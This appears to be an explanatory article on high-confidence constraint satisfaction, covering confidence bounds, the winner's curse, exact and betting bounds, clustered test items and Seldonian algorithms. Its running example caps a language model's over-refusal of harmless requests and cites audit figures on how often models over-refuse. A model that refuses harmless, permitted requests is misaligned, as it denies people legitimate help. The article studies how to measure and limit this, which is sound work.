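# High-confidence constraint satisfaction: confidence bounds and safety margins

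## Why a measured pass can hide a violated limit

High-confidence constraint satisfaction means accepting an optimized solution only when data show, with a small, stated chance of error, that it respects a required limit. The practice comes from statistics and operations research, and engineers now apply it to machine learning as well. It is useful because optimizing one quantity while holding another within a limit tends to produce a solution close to that limit, where an ordinary measurement cannot reliably show whether the solution meets it.

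Suppose a developer tunes a language model to refuse harmful requests. This kind of training often makes a model refuse harmless requests too, a side effect called over-refusal (Kim and Kumar, 2026, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*). *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. The developer therefore decides that the model may refuse at most 5% of harmless requests, and checks this on 400 harmless requests not used in the tuning.

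### The basic terms

The share of harmful requests that the model refuses is the *objective*, the quantity the developer wants to improve. The share of harmless requests it refuses is the *guardrail metric*, a quantity that must stay within a *limit* (here 5%).

The developer cares about the refusal rate over all the harmless requests that users might send, which nobody can measure. The 400 requests are a *sample* from this larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, likewise recommends treating test questions as random draws from a vast, unseen pool. Evaluators do not always make clear whether they do this. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, a report from the US standards agency NIST separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the broader population of similar questions. If the developer cared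 only about these 400 requests, the measured rate would show whether the model meets the limit, apart from any randomness in its answers. Sampling is a problem because the limit also applies to requests that were not tested.

Suppose the model refuses 18 of the 400 requests. The *point estimate* of its refusal rate is then 4.5%, the value measured on the sample. It makes no allowance for sampling error, which arises because the result depends on which requests were sampled. A *confidence bound* adds that allowance. It is computed from the same sample and lies on the safe side of the true value except with probability at most δ (delta). For a refusal rate, the safe side is above the true value, so the developer needs an upper bound. If the developer approves a model only when this bound is within the limit, the chance of approving a model that breaks the limit is at most δ, over the draw of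 the data. A common choice for δ is 5%.

δ describes the procedure and not any single model, which either respects the limit or does not. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains confidence through repetition: if analysts sampled the same population many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The share of repeated samples in which a bound is correct is its *coverage*, and a valid bound has coverage of at least 1 − δ. Not every published error bar achieves this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual intervals, which rest on the central limit theorem, miss their promised coverage on small sets of test questions.

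The 400 requests are also *held-out data*, meaning data that the developer uses only to test the solution, not to find it.

When a guardrail metric is better low, as a refusal rate is, its upper bound must lie at or below the limit, and when it is better high, as accuracy is, its lower bound must lie at or above the limit. The rules are equivalent because the developer could instead count the harmless requests that the model answers and require at least 95%, and an upper bound of 4.8% on refusals would become a lower bound of 95.2% on answers. Spotify's *Guardrail metrics with non-inferiority margins*, a lesson on running product experiments, gives an example in which higher is better. A company will tolerate a fall of 1% in purchases per visitor. The experiment shows a fall of 0.2%, with an interval from −0.7% to +0.3%. The change passes because −0.7%, the bad end of the interval, is still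 better than −1%.

### How often luck produces a pass

Now suppose the model's true refusal rate on harmless requests is 5.5%, slightly over the limit. Across samples of 400 requests, it will refuse 22 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Any count of 20 or fewer gives a point estimate of 5% or less, and under the binomial distribution this happens 38% of the time. A developer who relies on the point estimate would then make a *false pass*, approving a model that violates the limit.

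A model whose true rate is exactly at the 5% limit has a measured rate of 5% or less about 56% of the time, which is more than half because a count of exactly 20 also passes. If the true rate is 6%, the chance of a false pass is nearly one in four. At 7% it is about one in fifteen, and at 10% it is negligible.

Four hundred requests are therefore plenty to catch a gross violation. If most models that reach the test were far from the limit, on either side, the point estimate would be good enough.

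### Why optimized solutions gather at the limit

If a single setting controls how strict the model is, raising it catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. At a true over-refusal rate of 3%, the model still lets through some harmful requests that a stricter setting would stop without exceeding the 5% limit. The developer therefore raises the setting until the rate reaches 5%. Whenever loosening a limit would improve the objective, the best permitted solution lies on the limit, where a measurement is about equally likely to show a pass or a violation.

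*Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (Lam and Qian, 2019) gives the general argument. An optimizer that relies only on a sample average will push its solution to the edge of the measured constraint. If the average makes that solution look better than it is, the true value violates the limit. Lam and Qian grant that this may not happen when the best solution is well inside the permitted region, but nobody knows beforehand whether it is. They therefore conclude that constrained optimization needs some safety margin on top of the point estimate.

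Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a standard packing problem in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items whose uncertain total weight stays within capacity in at least 90% of cases. The usual method requires the weight to stay within capacity in at least 90% of sampled cases. It found valuable sets, but these often exceeded capacity in more than 10% of all cases. Methods that guarantee the constraint by design found sets that met it but were worth several percent less. The good sets that met the constraint were close to its limit.

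This argument depends on a real conflict between the objective and the guardrail. The conflict begins once no remaining change improves both, and a competent optimizer will reach that point. Before then, a badly trained language model can both over-refuse and comply with harmful requests, and its developer can reduce both faults at once. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between these faults across the 21 models they tested (r = −0.032), and one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored below 1% on both. These results don't rule out the conflict, because they compare models with different makers and different training.

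A simulation in which the conflict can be switched on and off gives better evidence. In *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, Kim, Byun and Jang (2026) built a model of New York ride-hailing from 3.1 million real trips. The platform pays drivers extra to work in selected zones, which raises total trips but can draw drivers away from neighbouring zones. The guardrail is that trips in the 46 zones where riders wait longest may not fall by more than a set amount. Because the effects are simulated, the researchers know which plans truly break it.

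In one scenario, the drain on neighbours affects every zone, so a plan that harms the guarded zones usually lowers total trips as well. Among plans whose point estimate met the tolerance, the selection rule picked the one with the highest estimated gain. This led to violations in 25 of 3,216 selections, under 1%. In the other scenario, the drain affects only the guarded zones, and the plan with the most trips may be unsafe. With the same amount of data, the same rule led to violations in 755 of 4,722 selections, or 16%.

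### The winner's curse

Developers usually produce many candidate models, measure them all and keep the one that looks best. The measured performance of the chosen model is then biased upwards, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*, as defined in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024). Each score depends partly on merit and partly on luck, so choosing the highest score favours models that were lucky when measured. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option performs worse than its estimate on average, even when every individual estimate is unbiased.

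The effect grows with the number of candidates. Among sixteen equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, the luckiest measurement is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the true value. If sixteen models all truly refused 6.5% of harmless requests, and the developer tested each on a separate sample of 400 such requests, the lowest measured rate would average about 4.4%.

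With a guardrail, the curse comes from how the developer chooses among candidates. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural procedure as estimating every candidate's risk and taking the most aggressively optimized one that still looks safe, and points out that this favours estimates that understate the risk. For example, a developer might have seven versions of a model, with true over-refusal rates from 4% to 7% in steps of half a percentage point, each stricter than the last and better at refusing harmful requests. The developer measures each on a separate 400 requests and deploys the strictest that comes in at or below the 5% limit. About six times in ten, the deployed version's true rate is above the limit. If all seven share the same 400 requests, their errors tend to move together and the figure is likely to be lower. It cannot drop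 below 38%, though, because the 5.5% version passes that often, and whenever it passes, the developer deploys either that version or a stricter one that also breaks the limit.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better on a small set of test items. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

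To correct the bias in the gain they reported, they scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This worked on average, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. Similarly, keeping the developer's 400 requests out of the search prevents the winner's curse from distorting the test, but it does not reduce the ordinary sampling error, which still gives a 38% chance of a false pass.

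### Requiring the bound to clear the limit

The alternative is to approve a solution only if its confidence bound, computed on held-out data, satisfies the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this rule to language models. Its method uses one part of the data to find a candidate model and the other to compute an upper bound on that model's harmful behaviour. It can return "No Solution Found" when there is too little evidence, so a model does not pass merely because it has not been shown to break the limit.

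For the developer with 400 requests and δ at 5%, the rule permits at most 12 refusals, a measured rate of 3%. The model with a true refusal rate of 5.5% would now pass less than 2% of the time. If the developer tests several candidates on the same requests, the bound needs a further correction. In the ride-hailing simulation, a bound that allowed for sampling error across all the candidate plans cut violations from 16% of selections to 0.7%. Kim and colleagues then added an allowance for bias in their estimates, which reduced violations to 0.06%, or 2 of 3,571 selections.

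This protection also causes some safe solutions to be rejected. A model whose true refusal rate on harmless requests is 4% is within the limit, but it would fail the developer's stricter test about four times in five. In the simulation, the full method chose no plan in about a quarter of the runs, compared with under 2% for the point-estimate rule. Over all runs, it obtained 54% of the gain that could have been achieved safely from the same plans with perfect knowledge.

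High-confidence guarantees also require a lot of data. An experiment large enough to reveal a big deterioration may be far too small to show that a metric lies within a narrow margin, and Spotify warns teams about this when they switch to such tests. Some problems need an impractical amount of data, according to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early paper on algorithms with these guarantees. In the ride-hailing scenario with the conflict, the method chose nothing in 76% of runs when it had one month of simulated data, and in 4% when it had two years.

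## How the confidence bound is computed

Suppose the tuned model refuses 12 of the 400 harmless requests, a measured rate of 3%. Several standard formulas can convert this result into an upper bound. The bounds range from 4.4% to 9.1%, so whether the model meets the 5% limit depends on which formula is used.

All of these formulas assume that the developer fixes the number of requests beforehand, draws each one independently from the population that matters, chooses the model without looking at them, and labels every answer correctly. Under these assumptions, some formulas keep the chance of error at or below δ for any sample size. Others are approximations that become accurate as the sample grows, but their results don't show when the sample is too small.

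Below, n is the number of requests, p̂ is the measured refusal rate, δ is 0.05, and ln is the natural logarithm.

### Two approximations: the normal bound and the bootstrap

According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean only 5% of the time. If the measured rate is unlikely to be further below the true rate than that, then adding the same distance to the measured rate gives an upper bound:

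upper bound = p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the *standard error*, an estimate of how much the measured rate varies from sample to sample. Here it is 0.85 percentage points, so the bound is 3% + 1.4% = 4.4%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* was an early attempt to bring this practice to language-model tests, where reports often gave only the score. It recommends reporting the standard error beside every score and uses a multiplier of 1.96, which gives a two-sided 95% interval that misses the true value about 2.5% of the time on each side. A developer with an upper limit cares about only one side, and can use 1.645 to allow the whole 5% error there.

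When the metric is not yes-or-no, the sample variance replaces p̂(1 − p̂). Student's t bound uses a larger multiplier to account for the error in estimating that variance. The multiplier is 1.83 with 10 observations and 1.65 with 400, so the adjustment makes no visible difference here. The t bound is exact if the individual measurements are normally distributed. Refusals are not, so the bound is approximate for them.

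The *bootstrap* uses simulation instead of the bell curve. The developer draws 400 results at random from the 400 observed ones, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of simulated refusal rates, which shows roughly how much the measured rate could have varied. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, sets the upper bound at the value below which 95% of the simulated rates lie. For 12 refusals in 400, the bound is 4.5%, or 18 refusals.

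The bootstrap is popular because it works for almost any metric, including ones with no convenient formula. But it can only redraw from the results already in the sample. If the model refused nothing, every simulated sample also has no refusals, so the bound is 0%, the same as the normal-approximation formula gives.

### The exact binomial bound

For a count of failures there is no need to approximate. If every request has the same chance of drawing a refusal, the number of refusals follows the binomial distribution, and the developer can compute directly how surprising a low count would be. The method, which statisticians name after Clopper and Pearson, rules out every true rate at which 12 or fewer refusals would occur less than 5% of the time. The upper bound U is the rate at which that probability is exactly δ:

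P(at most 12 refusals in 400, if the true rate is U) = δ

If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 400 would contain 12 or fewer refusals only 3.6% of the time, so the developer can rule out a 5% rate. The bound is about 4.8%, the true rate at which this probability reaches 5%, so the model passes.

The guarantee holds at every sample size and every true rate, but it requires a little extra width because refusals come in whole numbers. With 13 refusals, the corresponding probability at a true rate of 5% is 6.1%, which is too high. No cut-off gives exactly 5%, so the developer has to use 12, which makes the test slightly stricter than intended.

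The calculation is simple when there are no failures. A model with true refusal rate U refuses none of n requests with probability (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a bound of almost exactly 3/n, known as the *rule of three*, because ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0. No refusals in 400 requests gives an upper bound of about 0.75%, and 59 requests without a refusal are enough to pass a 5% limit.

### Guaranteed bounds for graded scores

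The exact bound works only for yes-or-no results. If the developer counts a half-answered request as 0.5 of a refusal, the binomial distribution no longer applies. Several other bounds require only that scores fall within a known range, here from 0 to 1. A guarantee needs some restriction like this, because if a score could be arbitrarily large, one rare value missing from the sample could raise the true average by any amount.

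*Hoeffding's inequality* is the simplest of these. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give it in this one-sided form:

upper bound = p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the measured average falls below the true average by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

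The allowance depends only on n and δ, so it has to be large enough for the most variable scores possible, an even mix of zeros and ones with a variance of 0.25. Refusals at a rate of 3% have a variance of about 0.03, so Hoeffding's inequality allows for far more noise than is present and gives a bound of 9.1%. Even a model that refused nothing would have a bound of 6.1% with 400 requests, and no model could pass a 5% limit with fewer than 600.

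If the developer knew the true variance, a related result, Bennett's inequality, would help a great deal. With a variance of 0.0291, it would give a bound of 5.3%. The true variance is unknown, however, and Maurer and Pontil replaced it with V, the variance measured in the sample. The result is their *empirical Bernstein bound*:

upper bound = p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The measured variance can be too low by chance. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that δ becomes δ/2 inside the logarithm because the error probability has to cover two possible mistakes, one about the variance and one about the average. For the 12 refusals, the square root adds 2.3 percentage points and the last term adds 2.2, giving a bound of 7.5%.

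The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the square-root term. With 4,000 requests and the same 3% rate, the empirical Bernstein bound is 3.9%, against 4.9% for Hoeffding and 3.5% for the exact method. Empirical Bernstein's advantage over Hoeffding depends on low variance. If the model refused half of 400 requests, the empirical Bernstein allowance would be 9.0 points, while Hoeffding's would still be 6.1.

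### Bounds from betting

A newer family of bounds is based on imaginary bets. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) test each candidate value of the true average by betting against it. Winning a lot of money is good evidence that the candidate value is wrong.

To test whether the true refusal rate could be some value m, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that refusals are rarer than m. If X is the next result (1 for a refusal, 0 for an answer), the gambler's capital is multiplied by

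1 + λ(m − X)

where λ, the size of the bet, is chosen before seeing X and kept small enough that the capital can never become negative. If the true rate is m, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at one unit. If the true rate is higher than m, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ, or 20 units, is at most 5%. The developer can therefore exclude any m against which the gambler reaches 20 units. The upper bound is the highest rate that survives.

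A gambler who guesses in advance that the true rate is about 3% could sensibly bet against m = 5% with λ = 0.42. This bet multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.021 after each answered request and by 0.6 after each refusal. After 388 answers and 12 refusals, the gambler has about 7 units, too few to exclude 5%. The corresponding strategy against m = 6% ends with about 48 units, which is enough to exclude 6%. The lowest rate the gambler can exclude is about 5.6%, so the model narrowly fails.

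A fixed bet works well only if the guess is good. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the bets as results arrive, using the average and variance observed so far. The guarantee still holds because they set each bet before seeing its result. For yes-or-no data, the exact binomial bound is still better, since it uses the full distribution of the count. The betting method works best with graded scores. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, it gave narrower intervals than the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein methods, especially when the scores had low variance and a lopsided distribution.

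*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the older Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals correspond to particular betting schemes. The main drawback of better bets is inconvenience, because there is usually no formula to solve by hand and a computer has to search over candidate values. The answer can also depend slightly on the order of the results. However, the betting bound can stay valid when a developer checks the results repeatedly as they come in.

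### What the choice changes

The table compares the bounds for δ = 0.05. The fourth column gives the largest number of refusals, out of 400, that a model could have and still pass a 5% limit. The last column gives the chance that a model whose true refusal rate is exactly 5% would pass. This chance should be at most 5%.

| Method | Bound for 12 refusals | Bound for 0 refusals | Most refusals that pass | Chance of passing at a true rate of 5% |
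|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.4% | 0% | 13 | 6.1% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 4.5% | 0% | 14 | 9.9% |
| Exact binomial | 4.8% | 0.75% | 12 | 3.6% |
| Betting, with a fixed guess of 3% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 10 | 0.9% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 7.5% | 2.2% | 5 | under 0.01% |
| Hoeffding | 9.1% | 6.1% | none | 0% |

The normal and bootstrap approximations both have error rates above the intended 5%. The bootstrap's is twice the intended rate, even though its bound for 12 refusals is more conservative than the normal one. The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds keep the error rate below 5%, but they are so conservative that they reject many models whose true rate is well within the limit.

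For a yes-or-no guardrail metric, there is little reason to use anything other than the exact bound or a close variant. Standard statistical software computes the exact bound, which is almost as tight as a valid bound can be. The wider bounds are for metrics to which the exact bound does not apply.

### Where the approximations miss

The normal bound does worst when failures are rare. Suppose the true refusal rate is 1% and the developer tests 100 requests. In 37% of such samples the model refuses nothing, and the bound is 0%, which is below the true rate. A nominal 95% bound therefore covers the true rate in only 63% of samples.

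The normal bound's coverage also jumps unpredictably as the true rate changes. With 400 requests, the bound falls below the true rate 6.1% of the time when that rate is 5.00%, but 9.6% of the time when it is 5.02%. The jump occurs because a count of 14 refusals gives a bound of 5.01%, which is above the first rate but below the second. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this erratic behaviour is more persistent than statisticians had appreciated. They also warned against the common textbook rules for deciding when the normal interval is safe to use.

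*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* measured the coverage of different types of interval at the sizes typical of specialized language-model tests. The researchers drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100% and simulated test results from them. With 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. This shortfall may understate the problem for a developer with a low limit on failures, who works at one extreme of accuracy and needs protection on only one side. It is an average over all accuracies, most of them far from the extremes, and it combines errors on both sides.

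Two alternatives did well in these simulations. The Wilson interval is a normal approximation that computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the measured one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no failures. A simple Bayesian interval treats all rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. The researchers prefer both to the exact interval, which they consider needlessly wide. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a different Bayesian interval for small samples.

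That preference makes sense for reporting a score, where readers expect an interval that is right 95% of the time on average, but less so for a safety limit. A bound with 95% coverage on average can still fail too often at particular refusal rates. With no refusals in 400, for example, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.67%, yet a model with a true rate of 0.68% would produce that result 6.5% of the time. The alternatives to the exact method are also only slightly tighter here. For 12 refusals, the Wilson bound is 4.7% and the Bayesian bound is 4.8%, and like the exact method, neither would pass a model with 13.

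Skewed measurements cause similar problems at much larger sample sizes. A guardrail on response time or cost per request, for example, may have many small values and a few very large ones. If a sample contains too few of the large values, its average and standard deviation are both too low, and both errors lower the bound. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, simulated intervals for data from an exponential distribution, a standard example of a long right tail, to find how many observations each method needs before its error rate on each side is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%.

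The ordinary t interval needed about 4,800 observations, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 30. The percentile bootstrap needed about 2,400, and a refined version, the *bootstrap t*, needed only 101. The bootstrap t resamples the average's distance from the true value, measured in standard errors, rather than just the average, so it accounts for the skew in that distance. With fewer observations than these, all of the intervals were too short on the right, which is the dangerous side for an upper limit. The weighted estimates that some Seldonian algorithms use can be skewed in the same way.

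### Related test items

Every formula above, including the guaranteed ones, depends on the 400 requests being independent. But a developer might write 40 templates and make ten variants of each, changing a name or a detail. If the model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse others from the same template, so the ten results contain less information than ten unrelated ones. The formulas then give a bound that is too low.

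Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The *effective sample size* is the number of items divided by the design effect. With ten variants per template and a fairly low ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 400 requests give about as much information as 143 independent ones. The normal bound for a 3% refusal rate rises from 4.4% to 5.3%, and the model no longer passes.

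*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends *clustered standard errors*, which use the test results to estimate the loss of precision. For every pair of items in the same cluster, the method multiplies one item's deviation from the overall average by the other's. If items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive, and adding them to the ordinary variance makes the standard error larger. If the items are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

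The correction can be substantial. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which implies that its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each maths question into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Asking the same question several times creates clusters too. A developer might collect five answers to each of the 400 requests because a language model's answers vary, but the 2,000 answers are not independent observations. The guide advises averaging the answers to each request and treating the 400 averages as the data points. Averaging reduces the noise from the model's randomness but not the noise from the choice of requests, so collecting more answers per request soon stops helping. The exact binomial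 bound can't be used on the averages because they are graded scores.

Clustered standard errors are an approximation that requires many clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that intervals based on them missed their intended coverage on small tests. In its comparison, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters had the right coverage at every test size.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a language model on school maths problems made from templates, with 100 problems in each test. When every problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated tests. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was the same width in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

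Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised that coverage to 85%. The same correction gave 0% coverage when all 40 programming tasks in a test came from one software project, because a sample from a single source contains no information about how sources differ.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data. A pilot with 15 different original questions gave a ρ of 0.74, and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly brought coverage on the concentrated maths tests to between 93% and 98%. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage fell as low as 76%, so a developer whose metric combines several attempts cannot assume that the same correction will work.

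A developer could get a guaranteed bound by treating each template's refusal rate as a single observation between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the 40 rates if the templates are independent and have the same number of variants, but its allowance is 19 percentage points. It is much better to write more templates with fewer variants each, because the allowance shrinks as the number of templates grows.

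### Guidance for evaluators

Official guidance has begun to address these issues, though mostly for reporting scores. ExecutiveGov reports that a NIST draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with test results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarizes a separate NIST report that compares simple averages with mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question alongside the ability of each language model. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals, but they rest on more assumptions. Evaluators can partly check these assumptions, but a bound that depends on them lacks the guarantee of the exact binomial bound.

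*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that outside evaluators use a power analysis to check whether a test has enough items. The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the European Union, Japan and the United States. The document does not cover interpreting the results or testing refusals, so a developer with a 5% limit on refusals would still have to choose the bound and the error probability itself.

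## Seldonian algorithms: search on one part of the data, test on another

A confidence bound can check a model after a developer has tuned it. A *Seldonian algorithm* makes this check part of the tuning. It searches for a good solution on one part of the data, tests that solution on the other part, and returns it only if it passes. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presented the general framework and several algorithms that follow it, expanding on the earlier *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*.

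### The definition

Let D be the data, a the algorithm, and a(D) the solution that the algorithm returns when someone runs it on D. The user describes the unwanted behaviour with a function g, which is above zero for any solution θ that misbehaves. For the developer with the 5% limit, g(θ) is the model's true refusal rate on harmless requests minus 0.05. The algorithm is Seldonian if

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

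As before, the probability is over the draw of the data. Here the data determine the outcome of both the search and the test, so δ limits the share of runs of the whole procedure that would return a model that refuses too much.

The condition applies to the algorithm, not to individual solutions. Thomas and colleagues considered a more obvious rule, which accepts every solution that the data show to be safe with confidence 1 − δ and then picks the best of them. Each judgement has at most a δ chance of being wrong, but the algorithm makes many judgements on the same data, so the chance that the chosen solution is unsafe can be as high as δ times the number of solutions.

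The 5% is also a share of all runs, including those that return nothing, rather than a share of the approved models. If every candidate from the developer's search had a true refusal rate of 5.5%, fewer than 2% of the runs would end in approval, which is well within the guarantee, but every approved model would break the limit.

### Moving the burden to the designer

In ordinary machine learning, the user picks a set of permitted solutions and an objective, and the algorithm looks for the best solution in the set. To prevent a side effect, the user can remove the bad solutions from the set, which requires knowing which ones they are, or subtract a penalty for the side effect from the objective, which requires choosing how heavily to weight it. If the weight is too small, the side effect persists, and if it is too large, performance suffers needlessly. The user also can't determine from the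 weight how likely a violation is.

Thomas and colleagues want the algorithm's designer to do this work instead. The designer has to ensure that the algorithm satisfies the condition for a broad class of constraints, without knowing which one a user will choose. The user then supplies g and δ. They argue that users are often experts in medicine or lending and not in statistics, so it is unreasonable to rely on them to get the weights right. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the research group's website, adds that a user may only need to recognize bad outcomes. For example, a doctor could mark which blood-sugar records look dangerous without knowing which insulin pump settings cause them.

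The user must still think of the unwanted behaviour and define it well, and the framework does not protect against behaviour that nobody considered.

The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who uses mathematics to predict the future of societies. Asimov also invented the three laws of robotics, which include an absolute ban on harming humans and fail in his stories partly because they are absolute. An algorithm that had to be certain of never doing harm could hardly ever act. Thomas and colleagues chose Seldon because his predictions, unlike the laws, are probabilistic.

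### The algorithm step by step

The regression and classification algorithms in the 2019 paper share one structure:

```
Input: data D, objective f, constraint g, error probability δ

1. Split D into search data D1 and held-out data D2.
2. Using D1 only, find the solution with the best value of f
   among those predicted to pass the test in step 4.
   Call it the candidate.
3. Using D2 only, compute an upper bound on g(candidate)
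   with error probability δ.
4. If the bound is at most 0, return the candidate.
   Otherwise, return No Solution Found.
```

The regression algorithms put 20% of the data in D1 and 80% in D2. A developer who split 500 harmless requests the same way would use 100 to guide the search and 400 for the test.

The search predicts whether a solution will pass by combining the average and spread measured on D1 with the size of D2, since D2 will determine the width of the real bound. A solution predicted to fail scores worse than any solution predicted to pass, and its score worsens the further its predicted bound is over the limit. This steers the search back towards solutions that could pass.

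Steps 3 and 4 provide the whole guarantee. The algorithm chooses the candidate before it uses D2, so D2 is a fresh sample for testing one fixed solution. If that solution breaks the limit, it passes with probability at most δ, however poor the search was. The search affects only how good the candidate is and how often it passes.

The algorithm must be able to return *No Solution Found* because some requirements are impossible to satisfy. With fewer than 59 held-out requests, no model could pass the 5% limit. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023), which uses the same definition, notes that no useful algorithm can give the guarantee when the tolerance, δ and the dataset are all very small. The constraints may also contradict each other. If two groups of students really have different average grades, no predictor can give both groups the same average prediction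 and also make the same average error for both.

Thomas and colleagues formally treat No Solution Found as a solution and define it as safe. An algorithm that always returns it is therefore Seldonian, though useless. The definition makes sense only where doing nothing is acceptable, usually because an existing system can stay in place. A developer can keep using the previous language model, for example, but some decisions can't wait for more data. Users also can't tell from the output whether their constraints conflict or they have too little data, which the researchers list as an open problem.

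### Why the search aims inside the limit

If the search used the ordinary bound as its prediction, it would tend to choose a candidate that only just passes on D1, because optimization pushes solutions toward the limits of their constraints. That candidate would often fail on D2.

Suppose the test uses the normal bound on 400 requests, which permits at most 13 refusals. A search with the ordinary allowance could choose a model with a measured refusal rate of about 3.4%. Even if that were its true rate, the model would pass only about half the time. The true rate is probably higher, because the search favours models whose measured rates on D1 were low by chance.

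The algorithms based on Student's t bound therefore double the allowance during the search, but not in the test. In this example, the search would have to find a model with a measured rate of about 2.4%. If that were the model's true rate, it would pass the test nearly nine times in ten. However, it may refuse fewer harmful requests than a model nearer the limit.

The factor of two is a rule of thumb. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether it is always enough to bring the probability of No Solution Found to zero as the data grow, when a solution safely inside the limit exists. A wrong factor would waste data or performance, but could not make the returned solutions less safe.

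### Constraints that combine several quantities

Many constraints compare two groups. Suppose the developer also requires that the refusal rate on harmless requests be at most 6 percentage points higher in Spanish than in English. The held-out data contain 200 requests in each language, and the model refuses 10 of the Spanish ones (5%) and 6 of the English ones (3%).

One method bounds each rate separately, then subtracts the lower bound for English from the upper bound for Spanish to get the largest difference the bounds allow. Either bound could be wrong, so each gets half of δ. With normal bounds at 2.5% error, the Spanish rate is at most 8.0% and the English rate is at least 0.6%. The difference is at most 7.4 points, so the model fails.

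It is better to bound the difference directly where possible. The standard error of the difference is 1.96 points, so the upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 1.96 = 5.2 points, and the model passes. The separate bounds are wider because they allow for both estimated rates being wrong in the worst direction at once. The grade-prediction algorithm bounds the difference directly by pairing each student in one group with a student in the other and treating the difference between their prediction errors as a single measurement.

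The direct method needs an unbiased estimate of the whole quantity, and some formulas don't have one. For example, a common test in employment law is whether one group's selection rate is at least 80% of another's, but the ratio of two measured rates is a biased estimate of the true ratio. Thomas and colleagues instead bound each rate separately and combine the bounds. The lower bound on the ratio is the lower bound on the numerator divided by the upper bound on the denominator. Their classification algorithm lets a user type a formula made of error rates, arithmetic and absolute values, and computes the combined bound automatically. The Seldonian Toolkit, an open-source Python library from the same group, offers a similar interface to other developers.

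The framework gives every constraint its own δ. With three constraints at 5% each, the definition alone would permit at least one violation in as many as 15% of runs. If an algorithm tests only one candidate, the overall chance of a false pass is at most 5%, because a candidate that violates any constraint must pass that constraint's own test to be approved, and this happens at most 5% of the time.

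The same reasoning applies to a limit on a difference in either direction. Thomas and colleagues treat this limit as two constraints, one for each direction, and give each half of δ. This is more cautious than necessary, because the true difference cannot be too large in both directions at once.

### Guaranteed and quasi-Seldonian versions

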